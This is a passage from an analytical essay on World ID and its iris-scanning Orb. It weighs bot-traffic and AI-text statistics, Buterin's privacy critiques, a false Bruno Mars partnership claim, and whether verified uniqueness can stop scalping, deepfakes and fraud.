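Citation Needed estimated that new users received tokens worth about $59 at the launch, and they could claim one more each week. That sum matters far more to someone without work in Nairobi than to a programmer in Berlin, so the offer is hardest to refuse for those who need the money most. White cited April 2022 investigations by MIT Technology Review and BuzzFeed News, which found that recruits in poor communities did not always understand what they were agreeing to. Sada defends the tokens as a way to spread wealth more fairly, which explains why the company wants to give them away but does not address whether someone who badly needs $59 can freely refuse.

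Newer rewards work like discounts. Fans who use a verified World ID to buy a ticket for the rock band Thirty Seconds to Mars get a second ticket free and two merchandise vouchers, according to Metal Anarchy's *Thirty Seconds To Mars To Use Biometric Eye-Scanning Technology* (2026). Two friends therefore pay twice as much for their tickets if neither has a World ID.

Verification is harder to avoid at work than at a concert. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told Birchall that businesses would soon require verified digital identities for internal messages, workplace software and entry to buildings. Birchall concluded that opting out might become difficult in some parts of the digital economy. White cited India, where HIV patients found that they needed to supply their Aadhaar number to get antiretroviral drugs, although the number, which the government links to biometrics,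 was supposedly optional.

Kyle Samani, one of the project's investors, answered such worries by saying, more crudely, that people who don't want to scan their eyes don't have to. Sada made a similar point when he told TechRadar that verification should be optional. But he can't guarantee that it will be, because once many people have the credential, a promoter, an employer or a ministry decides whether to demand it. Some people can't comply because they live far from an Orb, or because a birth defect, surgery or disease has left them with an iris it can't read. Sada does not appear to have proposed any limit on who may require a World ID.

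### Whether World is able to be evil

In his July 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin saw risks to privacy, access, security and decentralisation. On decentralisation, he argued that outsiders cannot confirm that a particular Orb matches the published design. Its maker could therefore add a backdoor and create any number of fake human identities, even if all the software were perfect. White made the same point in Citation Needed, and added that if other manufacturers built Orbs too, somebody would have to inspect an enormous number of devices. A single rigged device could be used to register fake people and collect tokens that nobody could take back.

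Buterin did not reject the project. He thought a world with no proof of personhood might come to depend even more on governments and large companies, and he favoured combining several kinds of check.

Abrams interviewed Sada that week, soon after Buterin's essay came out. Sada called the Orb "the most private thing we could come up with" and said that by "not being able to be evil" he meant that every part of the system was intended to be open and verifiable. Publishing the code helps researchers find flaws in the design, but it doesn't let a shopper verify that the Orb in the mall is running that code.

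Sada may also have overstated how open the system was. In early 2024 he told CriptoNoticias that the Orb was open source and anyone could see all its specifications. But in its January 2026 email, which AEPD reproduces, the company listed the open-source release of the Orb's hardware among the past year's improvements. On its website, the company claimed only that much of the process and code was open. A system that could not be evil would also have to prevent its maker from approving a dishonest Orb, which publishing the design does not do.

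Buterin returned to the subject in 2025 in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge). This time he was less concerned with the hardware than with the rule of one identity per person. Today someone can post under their own name on one account and discuss their health or politics on another. If a site allows each human only one account, that person has to choose between them. An anonymous credential does not help, because it hides who owns the account but does not let them open a second one.

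His other worry was coercion. An app cannot derive a user's secret number from a nullifier. But under World ID's original design, a government or employer that forced someone to hand over the secret could compute that person's nullifier for every app and match the results to accounts. Worldcoin's documentation, which Citation Needed quoted in 2023, warned that people who failed to keep their keys private could expose even their past actions. World changed its nullifiers in April 2026, after Buterin's second essay.

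Buterin prefers to have many identity providers, none of them close to universal. Sada wants the protocol to belong to everyone, but he also expects every site to rely on proof of human. If most sites chose World ID, the result would be close to what Buterin warns against. Sada seems not to have replied to the later essay.

### The Bruno Mars announcement

At a company event on 17 April 2026, Sada announced that the singer Bruno Mars would use Concert Kit, World's new tool for reserving tickets for verified humans, on his Romantic Tour. The company also published Sada's remarks on its website. Five days later, Mars's management and the concert promoter Live Nation said in a joint statement that there was no partnership. "We were never even approached," they said, adding that they had learned of the claim only after the keynote. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Caught in What May Be His Most Spectacular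 Lie Yet* reports that they gave the statement to Wired.

VICE's *OpenAI CEO's Identity Verification Company Announced Fake Bruno Mars Partnership* (2026) reported that the company corrected its website and that a spokesperson confirmed it had no agreement with Mars. The company said it was working with Thirty Seconds to Mars instead, but did not explain the mistake. That partnership was real, and Hypebot's *Live Music Industry News* reported that the band would reserve tickets for verified humans at some of its British and German shows.

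VICE guessed that somebody had confused the two names. That could explain a slip on stage, but it is less convincing for a written post that also named Mars's tour. A deliberate lie makes little sense either, since Mars's management was bound to notice. Tangermann blamed Altman, although Sada made the announcement. Sada does not appear to have explained it publicly.

The mistake matters because people scanned by an Orb have to trust the company about much of what happens to their data. Outsiders could easily check Sada's statements about Bruno Mars and bans, and both were unreliable, so his assurances about what they cannot check need independent evidence. The mistake has no bearing on whether World ID's cryptography works.

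## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Do bots outnumber people?

Bots already request more web pages than people do. Thales, which owns the security firm Imperva, attributes 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots in its *Bad Bot Report* (2026), up from 51% the year before. Malicious bots made up 40% of traffic and harmless ones, such as search engine crawlers, 13%. IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found bots sent 57.6% of requests in June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027.

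AI explains only part of this. In Thales' figures, people produced 54% of traffic in 2015, years before ChatGPT, and their share rose to 63% in 2019 before it fell. AI bots averaged only 4.2% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. Crawlers that collect text to train models made up 85% of the AI traffic Thales could recognise, and these crawlers read pages but don't post. About 25 million of the bot requests Thales blocked each day were AI-driven, or roughly one in 1,900. Thales believes most AI-driven automation goes unrecognised, which is plausible, though it sells protection against bots.

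The share of fake accounts is much lower. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fakes made up 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, so people are clearly trying to create them in large numbers. Meta makes these estimates itself, and it has a reason to prefer a low figure because advertisers pay it to reach real people.

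In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) traced 3,389 Reddit accounts that users had identified as bots, and found that the number of active ones peaked during the pandemic and began to decline in early 2022. But to enter the study, an account needed ten votes on whether it was a "good bot" or a "bad bot". Covert bots seldom last long enough to collect that many, so the decline is mostly among helpful bots that nobody mistakes for people.

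The most recent numbers on posts come from firms that sell AI detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's browser extension flagged 18% of the social media posts it scanned between July and October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) used a rival detector on about a million posts of more than 50 words and classed 13.8% as AI-generated. Both samples contain only posts that people with a detector installed scrolled past, so neither represents social media as a whole.

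LinkedIn ranked highest in both, although its users generally post under their own names. Spero observes that people readily use AI to speak for them in professional settings. Most of these people could presumably pass an Orb scan. Sada's first premise therefore combines two different things, AI text and bots, and World ID addresses only bots.

The best academic count found very little AI text in political discussion, where Sada worries about manipulation. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined nine million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The share of AI text in the politics community did not exceed 1.28% in any month. The study counted only comments that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written, so the true figure was probably higher, and the newest data are two years old.

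AI text is growing fast across the whole web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages, but in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. The gap between 24% and 10% may be partly because Bestvater and colleagues reported what one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes.

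Blania made a far more dramatic forecast in May 2025, but TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025) gives two versions of it. In its list of key points, bots go from about 1% of internet content to over 90% within 24 months. In its longer summary, bot activity grows a hundredfold in 24 months, and AI "eventually" generates well over 90% of content, with no deadline.

The 24 months end in May 2027. If the share of pages with AI text keeps growing by 8.1 points a year, it will be about 30% by then and will reach 90% in late 2034. Growth has been accelerating, so the share may reach 90% sooner, but getting there by May 2027 would require a complete break with the trend. The forecast that activity will grow a hundredfold in two years is easier to believe. That requires tenfold growth each year, and the AI-driven attacks that Thales blocked rose 12.5-fold in 2025, although Thales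 also began detecting more kinds of AI bot that year.

Bots can harm a site long before they reach 90%. Pickles told Bateman that Digg, a discussion site similar to Reddit, had closed because bots and spam overwhelmed its defences. This supports Sada's argument better than any of the traffic figures do, because it is the kind of harm he describes.

### Can people tell?

People can fail badly at telling an AI from a person in text. Researchers at UC San Diego ran a three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and an AI and decides which is which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, according to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The model did much worse without the persona.

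In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in chats told humans from AI with 72% accuracy, which seems to contradict this. But the AI agents wrote much longer messages than people did, which gave judges a clue, and the agents' short messages often looked human. A fraudster can tell a model to write short messages. The San Diego result is therefore the better guide to what a competent fraudster could do, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model.

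Speech was harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no system that holds spoken conversations passed the test. Even synthetic voices reading scripts close to real conversations sounded less human than people did. Judges also mistook some people for machines, accepting real human conversations as human at most 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. A proof-of-human check could therefore also spare honest people the suspicion that they are machines.

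These judges knew they might be talking to a machine. An accountant who gets a call from the boss does not start with that suspicion, and the caller needs to fool only that accountant, perhaps for two minutes. Sada is right that human judgement is a poor defence against fraud.

The evidence on political influence is weaker. Blania cited a University of Zurich experiment in which researchers posted AI replies in one Reddit community, r/changemyview, and counted how often individual users said that a reply had changed their mind. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show that the replies shifted the opinions of entire Reddit communities, as TBPN Digest's account says, let alone that they could sway an election.

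Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Pakistani network that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and generate realistic video. It also describes an Iranian network that invented political scientists and used other fake accounts to amplify them, but Meta removed it before it had built a genuine audience. In the second half of 2025, when Norway, the Czech Republic, Ireland and the Netherlands held elections, Meta removed only one coordinated network aimed at European countries, and that one hadn't found an audience either. Meta can only report the networks it caught, so this is weak evidence that undetected networks failed too. Still, it is a reason to doubt that thousands of fake accounts automatically gain influence.

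Some AI messages in politics come from the campaigns themselves rather than impostors. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran campaigns' own websites, emails and X posts through AI detectors and found growing use of AI, often without disclosure. Real people at a campaign could verify its accounts, so voters couldn't tell from a human badge whether a person or AI wrote a message.

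### Does uniqueness stop the harm?

Ticket sales are the best test of Sada's argument, because they need exactly what World ID offers. Suppose a promoter allows four tickets per account. A broker with 1,000 fake accounts can buy 4,000. If every buyer must be a different verified person, the same broker can buy four. Getting 4,000 again means hiring 1,000 verified people, which is profitable if

4 × (resale price − original price) > fee per person.

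Sada says that fans pay 5 to 10 times the original price. If a $100 ticket resells for $500, each hired person brings in $1,600. The broker could pay 1,000 people $200 each and still make $1.4 million. If the ticket resells for $110, each person brings in only $40, and the scheme probably isn't worth the trouble. Uniqueness therefore becomes less effective against scalping as the markup rises, and is least effective at the concerts where scalpers charge the most. Even there, the broker has to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might keep the tickets or report the scheme, instead of running a script overnight.

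People have already sold their credentials. In May 2023, TechCrunch reported a black market in China for World IDs that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had obtained by having their eyes scanned. Face authentication makes this harder because the buyer would need the original owner to take a new selfie, but it is less effective against a broker who hires the owner for an afternoon.

The free second ticket that Thirty Seconds to Mars offers verified fans may make it more attractive for brokers to hire people with World IDs to buy tickets. Each fan gets one code to buy through Ticketmaster, according to *World Is Putting Humans First in a $35B Live Music Market*, a promotional article. Suppose the tickets are transferable, cost $100 each and resell for $120. A broker who paid for both would make $40, but a broker who got one free would make $140, which leaves much more to pay the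 person with the World ID.

Gadget Review's *30 Seconds to Mars Is Making Fans Scan Their Eyes* reports that this tour's reserved tickets require an Orb scan, while the ordinary sale stays open to everyone else. Brokers can still use their 1,000 fake accounts in the ordinary sale.

World tested the system in April 2026 at a free San Francisco concert by DJ Pee .Wee, an alias of the musician Anderson .Paak. World says it blocked over 100,000 bot requests and that nearly 1,000 verified people got tickets. Gizmodo's *Jared Leto and Sam Altman Say They Can Thwart Ticket Scalper Bots* repeats these figures but doubts that they prove much. One script can send 100,000 requests, so the count doesn't show how many scalpers tried, or whether any verified people claimed tickets for somebody else. A convincing test would compare how many tickets to paid concerts end up on resale sites with and without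 World ID.

Such a comparison could have started in Guatemala. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* reports that the singer Ricardo Arjona's reserved tickets for November 2025 went only to people with a World ID. The company's announcement said 86.5% of traffic on major ticketing sites in 2024 was automated. That figure shows the extent of automated traffic, but resale figures would be needed to show whether requiring a World ID reduced scalping.

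Deepfakes are a different problem, because a unique, verified human can post them. Pickles told Bateman that his team at Twitter used to separate the "behavior layer" from the "content layer" because each needed its own remedies. World ID can limit how many accounts one person uses to spread a fake video, but it cannot identify the video as fake.

Proof of human can do more on a live call, because World's Zoom check adds a face match before the blue badge appears. The face match stops a thief who has someone else's unlocked phone. Companies decide which calls require the check, according to Nusca. signumgc's *Prevent Double Human* recounts that Zoom's chief executive appeared at the April launch with a badge beside a couple of fake Alex Blanias.

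But people do not give a name when an Orb scans them. If a fraudster with a genuine World ID joins a call as "Chief Financial Officer", the face match can confirm only that the fraudster is the person the Orb scanned. Someone has to link the real officer's World ID to the officer's account. An employer can do this when it enrols staff, and the financial firms adopting the system plan to keep Orbs in their offices, but nobody has done it for a stranger on a dating site.

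### Is an Orb needed?

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a more general system in their 2024 paper *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The person uses a separate pseudonym on each website, so that neither the websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person or forge sound cryptography. Enrolling at an Orb uses the first of these limits, but enrolling in person at a post office would too.

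The table compares this idea with World ID and two other responses to fakes.

| System | What it proves | Whom people must trust | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID with an Orb scan | This is a living person who has not enrolled before | Tools for Humanity and the organisations that compare iris codes | People far from an Orb or with irises it cannot read |
| Personhood credentials | This person has at most one credential from a given issuer | Each issuer that a website accepts | People who meet no issuer's requirements |
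| Government identity wallet | A fact from official records, such as a name or age | The government | People without official papers or whose country has no wallet |
| Content provenance label | Which device or program made a file, and sometimes how someone edited it | Makers of cameras and software | People whose tools add no label |

Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers, so that no single one controlled access to the internet. But having several issuers loosens the limit on how many accounts each person can have. If a ticket site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could hold all five and buy 20 tickets instead of four. That is still far fewer than 4,000, and for most purposes the difference between one account and five hardly matters. The looser limit would also let people keep the separate accounts that Buterin fears they would lose.

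Government wallets could be among those issuers. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Blania warned in the TBPN interview that if governments made their ID mandatory for internet access, they could track every page people visit. His warning is a good argument against a badly designed wallet, but a weaker one against a wallet that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which World itself applies to passports. A wallet can also give a bank the customer's name when the bank needs it.

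Provenance labels address the problem of verified people posting deepfakes, because they describe the file rather than its owner. But a missing label doesn't show whether a file is real or fake, since many authentic photographs have none and a forger can remove one.

Blania argued that these alternatives would fail as AI improved, while the Orb would last. His working assumption was that a superintelligent AI would need at least ten years to create a fake iris or produce light that fools the Orb's sensors. That assumption covers only attempts to fool the Orb, and a criminal could instead hire verified people.

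So the case for the Orb is strongest when a service must allow exactly one account per person, anywhere in the world, including for people without official ID. Worldcoin's original coin giveaway fit that description, but a concert in Munich doesn't, since nearly everyone who attends will have some official ID.

### Will every site need it?

World has gained more partners. In April 2026, the login company Okta and the web-hosting company Vercel were working with World on ways to confirm that a human had approved an AI's actions, according to Axios. Tinder was extending its Japanese trial to the United States. The investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb in its office. By October, VanEck, Bain Capital and Zoom were adopting the system. Sada told WIRED that he was especially interested in social media companies and pleased that Reddit had begun testing World, according to Slashdot's *Gazing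 Into Sam Altman's Orb Could Solve Ticket Scalping*.

VanEck went from testing the check to adopting it within six months, which suggests that some firms find it useful. These firms have a lot to lose from a single fake, and they can tell their employees to enrol. A public website would find it harder to require the check, because few people are verified. Even if all 1.1 million verified North Americans live in the United States and Canada, they are only about one in 350 people there, so a shop that demanded an Orb scan would turn away nearly all its customers.

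Blania compares this stage to the early days of PayPal, which paid people to bring in friends because a payment network is useless while it is small. World's tokens serve the same purpose. In May 2025, when the company had 400 to 500 employees, he said it was struggling to keep up with demand. Thirteen months later, still far from its goal of a billion people, it began laying off staff. The layoffs are hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity, but the reason for them was unclear, so they don't prove that demand had disappeared.

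Pickles gave Bateman a good explanation of why adoption is slow. A bank may know that its CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots and keep them anyway, because replacing them takes money and staff time. It puts up with the fraud until the losses exceed the cost of a new system. By that reasoning, banks and ticket sellers will switch first, and a weather site may never switch.
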